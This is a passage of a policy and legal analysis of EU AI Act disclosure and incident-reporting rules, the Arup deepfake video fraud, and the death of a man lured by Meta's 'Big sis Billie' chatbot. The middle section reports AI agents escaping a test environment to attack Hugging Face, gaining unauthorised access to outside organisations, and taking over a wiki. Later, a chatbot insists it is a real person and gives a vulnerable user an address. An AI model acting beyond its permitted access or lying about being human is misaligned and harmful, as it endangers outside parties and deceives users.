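The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists chatbots, voice assistants, avatars and companion devices among the systems that must be disclosed as AI by the time the interaction begins. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss, a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need persistent reminders.

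The European Commission gives manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as reasons for the transparency rules, but a notice that people are dealing with AI corrects only the false belief that a person wrote or said something. People can know they are talking to a machine and still think it is impartial or has checked its figures. A reminder might have helped the woman who asked AskVet's chatbot about her dying dog and forgot she was talking to a bot, but it would not have helped the restaurant investor, who knew all along.

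The deepfake rule has a different weakness because it requires the person creating the deception to disclose it. Fraudsters won't label their fakes, and a mark that only machines can detect is of little use to someone listening on the phone. The rule should work better for advertisers, broadcasters and others who want to obey the law.

### When a company must report a harm

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four results:

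- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A business that uses the system must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the fine for failing to report can be up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

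The phrase "incident or malfunctioning" suggests that an incident can be something other than a malfunction, but the Act doesn't define the word "incident". The Commission tried to define it in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it put out for consultation in September 2025. Paragraph 8 describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. A chatbot that flatters people because its maker trained it to please them doesn't fit this description, because it is performing as trained.

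The draft is not consistent on this point. The same paragraph also cites the OECD, which counts harm from the mere use of a system, and the Commission says it wants to follow the OECD's framework where possible. Paragraph 12 gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, alongside misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime. That might cover a chatbot that is more flattering than its maker expected, but it would not cover one that is as flattering as its maker planned.

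Paragraph 13 is more generous about the human decision between the system and the loss. The incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the effect can be indirect. The Commission gives four examples:

| What the system does | What people then do |
|---|---|
| Analyses a medical scan incorrectly | A physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, which harms the patient |
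| Wrongly flags someone as a poor credit risk | A lender refuses the loan |
| Wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk | A doctor misses a condition that would have been easy to identify |
| Discards well-qualified job applicants because of their gender or ethnicity | An employer considers only the applicants who are left |

In these examples, the doctor's or lender's decision doesn't break the chain of causation, even though a doctor is trained and could have checked the output. That reasoning should apply even more strongly to a customer with no training. But every example begins with a bad output, incorrect in three and discriminatory in the fourth. None involves an output that is accurate, or merely agreeable, and still leads someone to a ruinous decision.

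The recruitment example comes closest to harm without malfunction, since the system may have accurately learned the preferences of past employers. Later in the draft guidance, the Commission describes an electricity system that cuts power to poor areas because it uses a stand-in for household income, and a risk-scoring tool that infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums. Both could be working as designed, so the Commission seems to accept that a working system can cause a serious incident, at least when it infringes fundamental rights.

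Victims of manipulation could therefore argue that a breach of the manipulation ban in Article 5 is itself an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But a regulator would have to prove each element of the ban. The draft also restricts reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so one misled investor would not be enough.

Paragraph 14 is a further obstacle because it excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", although it keeps those that arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. When a man invests his savings on a chatbot's word, his mistake is not unexpected, since the Act's article on human oversight warns of automation bias and companies design chatbots to be easy to trust. But a provider would say that the mistake is his own, because it tells users in its terms to check important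 information.

EU law on medical devices deals with the same problem differently. According to a footnote in the draft, its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If a confusing display leads a nurse to set the wrong dose on an infusion pump, the manufacturer may have to report the event even though the pump delivered the dose that was set. A similar clause for AI would cover many cases where a working system predictably misleads its users.

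Some results of manipulation would meet the draft's thresholds for harm, which cover a serious psychological disease that impairs everyday functioning and any condition that puts someone in hospital. Financial loss is less likely to qualify. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test suits a burnt-out car better than the restaurant investor's loss, because his money went to other people and was not damaged. He could cite another factor in the draft, the effect of a property loss on someone's livelihood.

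Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December 2026, so the text on deviations and user errors could still change. The delay has few immediate consequences, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the duties for those systems start in December 2027.

### The separate duty for the largest models

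The postponement does not affect providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 55(1)(c), they must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. This duty applies however the model is used, so it is the most likely way for an ordinary chatbot conversation to become a reportable event.

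The definition does not quite fit. Article 3(49) is about AI systems, such as a chatbot, while Article 55 is about the model underneath. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals with reporting in its Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines:

| Event | First report within |
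|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

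A company must report a death if it reasonably suspects that the model was a cause, even without proof. Mental harm explicitly counts. A cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results in Article 3(49), but the Code gives it its own reporting deadline. The Code sets no such deadline for a model that manipulates its users, although it treats "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk that companies must assess. Manipulation becomes reportable only when it leads to one of the listed harms.

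The Code asks companies to consider more than the incidents they have to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that three of the Code's measures refer to "near misses", a term that appears nowhere in the Act. The Code asks companies to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to reassess their safety frameworks or update their reports on a model if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. It also suggests ways to monitor a model after release, such as looking for patterns of use on public forums and social media. A company that did this thoroughly could notice many users posting about the same bad advice, even if no single case was serious enough to report.

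Hennis mainly discusses a report that OpenAI filed in 2026 after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI reported the event even though it did not obviously qualify as a serious incident, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and the damage to property was slight. The Code makes such reports easier because its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company could in principle also file a report when its chatbot had misled users. But only the user and, if it looks, the company can see a bad private conversation, whereas anyone could see the agents' messages filling the wiki.

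Under Article 26, only businesses that use a high-risk system must tell the company that provides it what they find. Consumers have no comparable duty, because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. These could help with harms that a user or an employee has already recognised.

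The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler's account suggests that these dealt with companies' general compliance. In the autumn it began asking about break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations without permission.

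The Act does not clearly cover even these events. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may not have to be reported. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found legal experts who question how far the regulators' powers extend when a model breaks out of a test. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

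The requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Questions about monitoring could eventually reveal users who were misled. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that when the Commission asked both companies for more details in November, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. None of the publicly known questions is about manipulation. It makes sense for a new regulator to start with break-ins, since they have identifiable victims and leave technical evidence.

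### A harm that lawmakers named

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties, also added two bans to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Before the change, an image generator that made a fake nude from a woman's photograph at a stranger's request did not fit well into any of the Act's categories. The generator had not malfunctioned. The manipulation ban didn't fit, because the picture harms her even if it doesn't distort anyone's decisions. Annex III did not mention such tools. Article 50 required a label, but labelling a fake nude doesn't stop it from humiliating the person in it.

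The new ban gives the provider a duty to prevent the harm. It applies to systems built to make such images, such as "nudify" apps. It also applies to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A business that uses a system to make such images also breaks the ban.

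A regulator has much less to prove under the new ban than under the manipulation ban. It doesn't have to show a purposeful technique, impaired judgment, a changed decision or significant harm. Lawmakers decided in advance that the image itself is the harm. They also made the provider responsible for the foreseeable results of other people misusing its product.

EU lawmakers acted when the subject was already prominent. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. Sexualisation was also the most common specific harm in Jiao and colleagues' data on minors. This harm is easy to document, report and count, and it was the first of its kind to get its own ban.

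Lawmakers could not copy the ban directly for flattery or emotional dependence. A moderator can usually recognise a fake nude by sight, but a sentence like "You have a real instinct for business" can cost one reader money and do another no harm, so a list of forbidden sentences would not work. The rule on foreseeable results would be easier to borrow. A law could require providers to test how often their chatbots endorse reckless plans or discourage users from seeing friends, and to have adequate safeguards if the results are bad. The regulator would then examine the product's general behaviour without having to prove why a particular user made a particular decision.

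The amending regulation may also help because it widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which include many of the most popular chatbots. A regulator that supervises both the model and the chatbot is better placed to tell whether the flattery came from the model's training or the product's design.

Other EU proposals could cover some of what the Act leaves out. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on manipulative interface designs (dark patterns), addictive design and unfair personalisation. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, observes that these subjects overlap with several existing laws, including the AI Act, and that it is not yet clear how legislators will fit them together. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers to the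 Commission, discussed companion chatbots or agents as possible topics for its future work.

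## The Arup video call: a fraud with no breach

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. The fraudsters' software worked as they intended, nobody broke into Arup's systems, and the banks received their instructions from a real employee. This is authorised payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into making the payment, so the order looks legitimate to the bank.

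### How the money left

The fraud began with a message from someone posing as Arup's chief financial officer in Britain, who invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, but according to Dezeen, which cites CNN, he felt reassured because other people on the call "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting telling him where to send money, then ended it in a hurry.

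The hurry makes sense if the police are right that the fraudsters made the video in advance, because nobody on the screen could have answered a question. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* (2024) says they apparently built it from public clips and recordings. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message.

The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts before he checked with head office and discovered the fraud. Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* that a week passed between the first contact and the company's own inquiries. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

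Accounts of the fakery differ slightly. Prakash describes deepfakes of several staff, while the Hong Kong Government mentions source material for only one executive. Arup's chair wrote of "fake voice, signatures and images" in the company's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025), so the fraudsters seem to have forged documents too.

Arup told the trade magazine Construction Briefing that "none of our internal systems were compromised". Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* that "it wasn't even a cyberattack in the purest sense". He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". Social engineering is the security industry's term for deceiving people instead of breaking into machines.

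### What happened to the money

The fraud and its associated costs came to £25.4 million, according to Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the year to March 2025. That was slightly more than the group's profit of £24.4 million for the year of the fraud. The accountants recorded the total under "communications and other overheads". Arup belongs to trusts that hold it for the benefit of current and former staff, so the loss fell on them.

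HK$200 million was worth about £20 million at the time, so the charge exceeds the stolen sum, which makes a large recovery unlikely. The following year's accounts don't mention a recovery either. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* describes the incident as resolved, but that seems to mean only that Arup booked no further cost. Press reports from spring 2024 mention no arrests, and the police were still investigating that June. Neither Arup nor the police appear to have announced an arrest or a recovery since.

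Speed matters in such cases. In March 2025 fraudsters used the same method on a company in Singapore, faking its chief executive on Zoom and using a non-disclosure agreement to keep the victim quiet. The victim sent over US$499,000 to a local account, and most of it went straight to Hong Kong. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025) reports that the two forces recovered the money (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). The Singapore victim made only one payment, while Arup's employee made 15 before anyone raised the alarm.

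Once the money has moved on, a victim can sue whoever received it. Hill Dickinson's *Hong Kong Court finds company unconnected with fraud unjustly enriched* describes a 2024 judgment for Idemitsu, a subsidiary of a Japanese petroleum group, whose managing director had followed instructions from someone posing as a superior. The court let the company recover from a recipient that had no part in the fraud. But Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026) explains that the accounts usually belong to shell companies with almost no capital, whose directors live in mainland China, beyond the reach of Hong Kong's courts. A victim who sues the shell companies can usually recover only what is left in the account.

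### Whether it was a cyber incident

A company that loses £25 million to criminals over a video link might not have to tell a cybersecurity regulator under the two best-known sets of rules.

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets security duties for companies in important sectors such as energy, transport and banking. It defines an incident as an "event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that people reach through network and information systems. Nobody stole, altered or blocked Arup's data. Only "authenticity" might fit, because the employee received a false image of his finance chief. But the fraudsters created a false transmission rather than tampering with a real one, and every system that carried it worked as intended.

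Even if a regulator accepted the argument about authenticity, companies have to report only incidents that significantly affect their services. A large financial loss can count as significant, which would favour reporting. But Arup's work for clients continued without interruption, and engineering design is not one of the directive's listed sectors.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. A fake meeting on a company laptop doesn't put the company's systems in jeopardy, though it may well be "conducted through"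 them. The definition also leaves out authenticity. Arup has no public shareholders, so the rule would not have applied to it anyway.

A listed company could still have to disclose such a loss under ordinary accounting rules, as a large and unusual cost. It might also have to explain why one employee could send so much money. In 2018 the Commission investigated nine listed companies that had lost almost $100 million in total to emails from fake executives and suppliers. It charged none of them, but it warned that the duty under securities law to keep adequate accounting controls extends to this kind of fraud, which means the victim company is itself legally required to guard against it.

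Other security bodies define incidents differently. Hong Kong's computer emergency team handled 15,740 information security incidents in the year to May 2026, 9,764 of them phishing, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). A team that counts phishing as an incident could record the email that started the Arup fraud, but the much more persuasive video would be hard to classify.

The fraud was easier to classify in the AI databases. AIID has an entry for it, and the OECD monitor picked it up from the news. Stolen money counts as harm to property under the OECD's definition, and the case belongs under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in the MIT scheme. The databases could record the fraud because Hong Kong police briefed reporters on it in February 2024. The police did not name the victim, but Arup confirmed in May that it was the company.

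### Who pays when the victim presses send

Payment law instead assigns losses according to whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank usually has to refund a customer if a thief steals their password and empties the account. But if the thief persuades the customer to make the transfer, the bank often doesn't have to refund them, because it followed a valid order.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who make electronic payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority". A consumer who promptly reports such a transfer normally loses no more than $50. The definition covers transfers that a fraudster makes with a password the consumer handed over, but not transfers that consumers are tricked into making themselves. The regulation also excludes business accounts and most bank wires.

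Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs business wires. If an employee with authority sends a payment order, it is the company's order. Even when an outsider sends it, the company may bear the loss if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

The receiving bank also faces little legal risk. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), scammers posing as a supplier gave a metal-products company new account details, and the company paid them more than $550,000. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account, but a federal appeals court overturned a judgment for the company because the credit union had not actually known about the mismatch.

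British law used to be just as strict. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman had sent £700,000 abroad because fraudsters convinced her this would protect her savings. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to question a customer's clear instruction. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised payment fraud, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The scheme covers individuals, small charities, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It reimburses up to £85,000 per claim, and only for payments to another UK account. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

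The EU is moving more cautiously. Its current rules require refunds only for unauthorised payments. In November 2025 negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will not apply before 2027. It will require banks to refund consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, if the consumers report the fraud to the police. It will also make payment companies cover losses if they lack proper fraud controls. Because the main refund right is limited to bank impersonation, it would not help a son deceived by someone posing as his father, or Arup, which was deceived by a fake finance chief.

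Euro-area banks must now also warn customers when a payee's name doesn't match the account. That should stop many payments on false invoices. It would do less against a fake boss, who can order a payment to a shell company under its real name.

Suppose that someone loses £1 million after a call from a faked relative or boss, and sends it to an account in the same country. The customer's own bank would owe roughly the following:

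| Rules | Consumer | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| US: Regulation E and Article 4A | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK reimbursement scheme | Up to £85,000 | Nothing |
| EU: current rules | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU: new regulation | Nothing, unless the bank lacked proper fraud controls | At most the same |

In 2026 a Hong Kong consumer received WhatsApp voice messages that matched his father's voice and manner of speaking, and he kept sending money until his savings were gone. ChinaTechNews.com's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026) puts the loss at HK$10 million. The British scheme would have refunded about a tenth of that. The Hong Kong Government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud* (2025) lists measures such as arrests, warnings and information-sharing between banks, but no duty to refund anyone.

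It may be reasonable to treat Arup less generously than this man. A company with almost 18,000 staff can require a second person to approve large payments, and a guaranteed refund would weaken its reason to do so. Holmes, a lawyer at the firm Stewarts, thinks two-step verification might have prevented the loss. But the British limit also excludes a builder with 30 employees, who is unlikely to have a treasury department and may lose the whole business.

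### Why insurance may not cover a deception

Large companies can buy insurance instead, though it often makes the same distinction as payment law. Cyber policies mainly pay for the consequences of a break-in or an outage. Crime policies cover theft, but some exclude "voluntary parting", which means handing over property willingly, even if tricked into it. Insurers sell separate cover for social engineering, usually with a much lower limit.

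*Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance* (2021) shows how much an insurance payout can depend on how a fraud is classified. A manufacturer received emails that appeared to come from a supplier and paid $1.025 million into the wrong account. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud, but only $100,000 for social engineering. The higher limit applied to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. Because employees had knowingly approved these payments, a federal appeals court limited the company's recovery to $100,000.

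Another appeals court was less strict in *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance* (2018), upholding cover for a loss of about $4.8 million. The fraudsters' code had made their emails appear in Medidata's system under its president's name, and the court treated that as computer fraud. On this reasoning, a company in Arup's position would do better to rely on the crude email than on the sophisticated video, because the email might have manipulated the company's mail system, while the video manipulated only a person.

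Arup has not said whether insurance paid any of its loss. Many insurance policies for social engineering fraud require an employee to verify a payment request through a separate channel, for example by phoning a number already on file. This is a sensible way to prevent fraud, but companies whose employees skip the check may not be covered, and they are the ones who most need the cover.

### The objection that fraud is already a crime

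Fraud already carries up to 14 years in prison in Hong Kong, as does handling the proceeds, so it isn't obvious why it needs an AI category. When a legislator asked how many blackmail cases had involved deepfakes, the government replied that AI is "not an independent category of crime but merely one of the tools". The police therefore could not say how many of the 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 involved deepfakes, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content* (2026). Greig made a similar point about Arup, observing that people have always deceived others for gain.

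Criminals also succeed with older tools. Conventus Law describes a Hong Kong email scam in which people impersonating a parent company's chief executive and president obtained about HK$500 million from Toyota Boshoku Europe, two and a half times what Arup lost. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (October 2026) reported a loss of $36.3 million to someone posing as a chairman on WhatsApp. It would be odd to give Arup a right to compensation that these companies lacked merely because the impostor who fooled Arup appeared on video.

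On punishment and refunds, I think the objection is hard to answer.

 

It is weaker on prevention. Most of the people arrested have peripheral roles. Of the 4,906 people Hong Kong police arrested for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of 2025, about 70% were holders of bank accounts that fraudsters borrow or rent. The organisers are often abroad, and the threat of 14 years in prison does little to deter someone who doesn't expect the police to find them.

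AI also defeated a safeguard in the Arup case. The employee distrusted the first message, and for most of the history of email fraud, seeing several colleagues on a video call would have been a good way to check it. The fraudsters used AI to fake the call. Companies and banks need to know when a safeguard stops working, and they can't learn that from a record that lists only "fraud, HK$200 million".

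The remedy may still have nothing to do with AI. Calling head office on a known number works equally well against a fake email and a fake video call, and it was how the employee eventually discovered the fraud. Advice specific to the technology goes out of date faster. For example, Hong Kong police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, which would have exposed a recording but may not expose a good live fake.

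The other practical reason for a category is to count cases. Hong Kong police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had received three cases. The Hong Kong Government later reported three for January to November 2024, one of which involved more than HK$360 million and led to 27 arrests. By comparison, figures from the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* imply about 43,000 deception cases of all kinds in 2025. Deepfake frauds were therefore very rare in the police figures, but a few involved very large sums.

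More recent totals don't separate deepfakes from other methods, so we can't tell from them whether deepfake fraud has surged. Kong reports in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* that losses to technology crime rose 18% in the first seven months of 2025 although the number of cases fell, and that police linked this to criminals using AI to find wealthy targets. In the first half of 2026, the city recorded 20,613 frauds of all kinds and losses of over HK$3.5 billion, both down 1% from a year earlier, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026). Even a separate count of deepfake fraud would miss victims who never learn that the voice was artificial.

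General fraud law also rarely applies to whoever supplied the tool, because a company that sells voice-cloning software is not normally a party to its customers' frauds unless it knows about them. Holmes suggests that victims may want to consider claims against technology providers, but Arup would first have to identify the provider, and nobody has publicly named the software. Lawmakers could instead require commercial voice-cloning services to confirm that speakers have agreed to have their voices copied, much as the EU now requires safeguards against fake nudes.

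Such a duty would not reach people who use open-source software, which anyone can download and run without a supplier watching. After the fraud, Greig used software of this kind to try to make a live deepfake of himself. It took about 45 minutes and the result wasn't very convincing, but a criminal with HK$200 million to gain would have more reason to keep trying.

Hong Kong has not settled the question either. Digital Watch's *Hong Kong details rules on online advertisements* reports that in June 2026 the government said existing laws cover deceptive online advertising, in reply to a question that included deepfake scams. A month later, the government said a law reform committee was studying how existing laws deal with crimes that computers make easier to commit, which may include offences involving deepfakes.

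## Meta's "Big sis Billie" and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he knew from Facebook Messenger and believed was a real woman. In the Arup fraud, criminals used a fake video call to steal money, but nobody was trying to rob Wongbandue. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, had offered the persona to the public, and it flirted with him much as the company's rules allowed.

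### A conversation of about a thousand words

The family gave the chat transcript to Reuters. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the mental focus he needed to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

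Wongbandue's first message to Big sis Billie was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The chatbot soon began to flirt, though he never asked for romantic roleplay. He called it his sister and told it, in garbled sentences, that he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". When he suggested that they meet before going any further, it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He proposed visiting it instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address in New York and a door code.

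On 25 March the family spent the day trying to keep Wongbandue at home. Linda put their daughter Julie on the phone to him, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda they couldn't stop her husband from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog, pulling a suitcase. About half an hour later he fell near a car park at Rutgers University, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

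Linda had assumed someone was luring him to the city to rob him. The family learned about Big sis Billie only when they looked through his phone the day after the fall.

### Why the label did not protect him

Meta disclosed that Big sis Billie was artificial. A notice at the top of the chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The chat was also in the same inbox as Wongbandue's messages from friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Reuters that putting chatbots where people expect personal messages makes them seem more human.

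A label also works only for people who understand it. When Julie saw the chat she said, "Mom, it's an AI", and Linda, a retired hospital nurse, answered, "It's a what?" If the term meant nothing to her, a small "AI" label was unlikely to warn her husband.

The most serious problem was that the chatbot contradicted its own AI label. Wongbandue had doubts and sensibly asked whether it was real. People probably give a direct answer more weight than a notice that scrolled past at the start. Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. A truthful answer would not help everyone, since people also grow attached to chatbots they know are artificial. But Wongbandue left the house because he believed a woman was waiting for him at an address.

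Lawmakers have relied heavily on notices. Horwitz reports that New York and Maine have passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't a person. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Meta's notice came close to meeting the requirement for the start of a conversation, and a thousand-word exchange can take much less than three hours, so a second notice might not have been required. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would have helped Wongbandue more. The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act may have that effect.

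### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta set rules for its chatbots in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which outputs were acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Horwitz obtained a copy and asked Meta about it in August 2025. The company confirmed it was genuine and removed some passages.

| Behaviour | Meta's standards | After Reuters asked |
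|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sensual conversation with a child | Acceptable | Removed |
| Romantic roleplay with an adult | Acceptable | Kept |
| Giving false information | Acceptable | Kept |
| Claiming to be a real person | No restriction | No change announced |
| Proposing to meet a user | No restriction | No change announced |

Horwitz's second article on the document appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the reporting that won a prize in 2026. The standards prohibited definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but they included "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A chatbot could therefore tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals.

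Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to reconcile with the document's list of those who approved it, which includes legal, public policy and engineering staff, among them the chief ethicist. But the standards also state that they don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" outputs. They set the limit of what staff should tolerate, so it would be unfair to read them as instructions to deceive a confused man.

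Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping users engaged. Two of them said the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained in 2024 that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They still flirted unless the user firmly rebuffed them, often suggested meeting in person, and reassured the user that they were real. Big sis Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Meta declined to give Reuters its revised standards, so outsiders can judge the rules only by what the chatbots do. *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Muse, a newer Meta chatbot, engaged in sexual roleplay as real people.

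### A working chatbot and a fatal fall

Meta promoted the original Billie persona as a confidante. Meta's rules allowed chatbots to be romantic and to say false things, and did not prohibit them from claiming to be human or inviting a user to visit. Meta had also warned users that some messages might be inaccurate. The transcript therefore shows little or no departure from those rules, which makes this the clearest of the cases of harm without malfunction.

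It matters whether a company tried to prevent a false statement or accepted it in advance, though one could object that a missing rule isn't a decision. Probably nobody at Meta wanted a chatbot to send a man to a made-up address, and Hoffmann might count the made-up address as an AI failure. But if Meta had trained its chatbots never to claim to be human and one had done so anyway, engineers would have had a fault to fix, whereas here Meta needed to change its rules.

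The immediate cause of Wongbandue's death was a fall on his way to the train. Meta could argue that he might have tripped on any evening walk. His family could answer that he would have been at home without the invitation, and that hurrying in the dark is dangerous for a confused man of 76. On Hart and Honoré's test, his decision to leave does not break the chain of causation, because it rested on the false claim that Billie was a real person. His impairment also casts doubt on how freely he made the decision.

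It would be harder to show that Meta should have foreseen a death. No employee was reading the chat, though the software had processed Wongbandue's messages about his stroke and confusion and kept generating flirtatious replies. The family's best evidence may be Meta's rules, which permitted romantic roleplay with adults and put no limit on invitations to meet in person. A company with such rules can reasonably expect some users to accept an invitation, and a few of those users to be old or ill.

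Meta would have viewed a human who behaved this way differently. Its internal documents, also described in the Pulitzer collection, count hoax dating profiles as scams. Such scammers usually want money, but Big sis Billie asked for none. Meta may have gained users' time on its service, but criminal fraud law was not written with that kind of gain in mind.

### Two records of one death

Both AIID and the OECD monitor recorded the case, but they classified it differently.

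| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources listed | One Reuters article | More than 30 articles |
| Classification | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | AI incident, physical harm (death) |
| Stated cause | AI, "unintentional" | The chatbot's "development and use" |
| Who classified it | Software, using the MIT taxonomy | Software, which also wrote the explanation |

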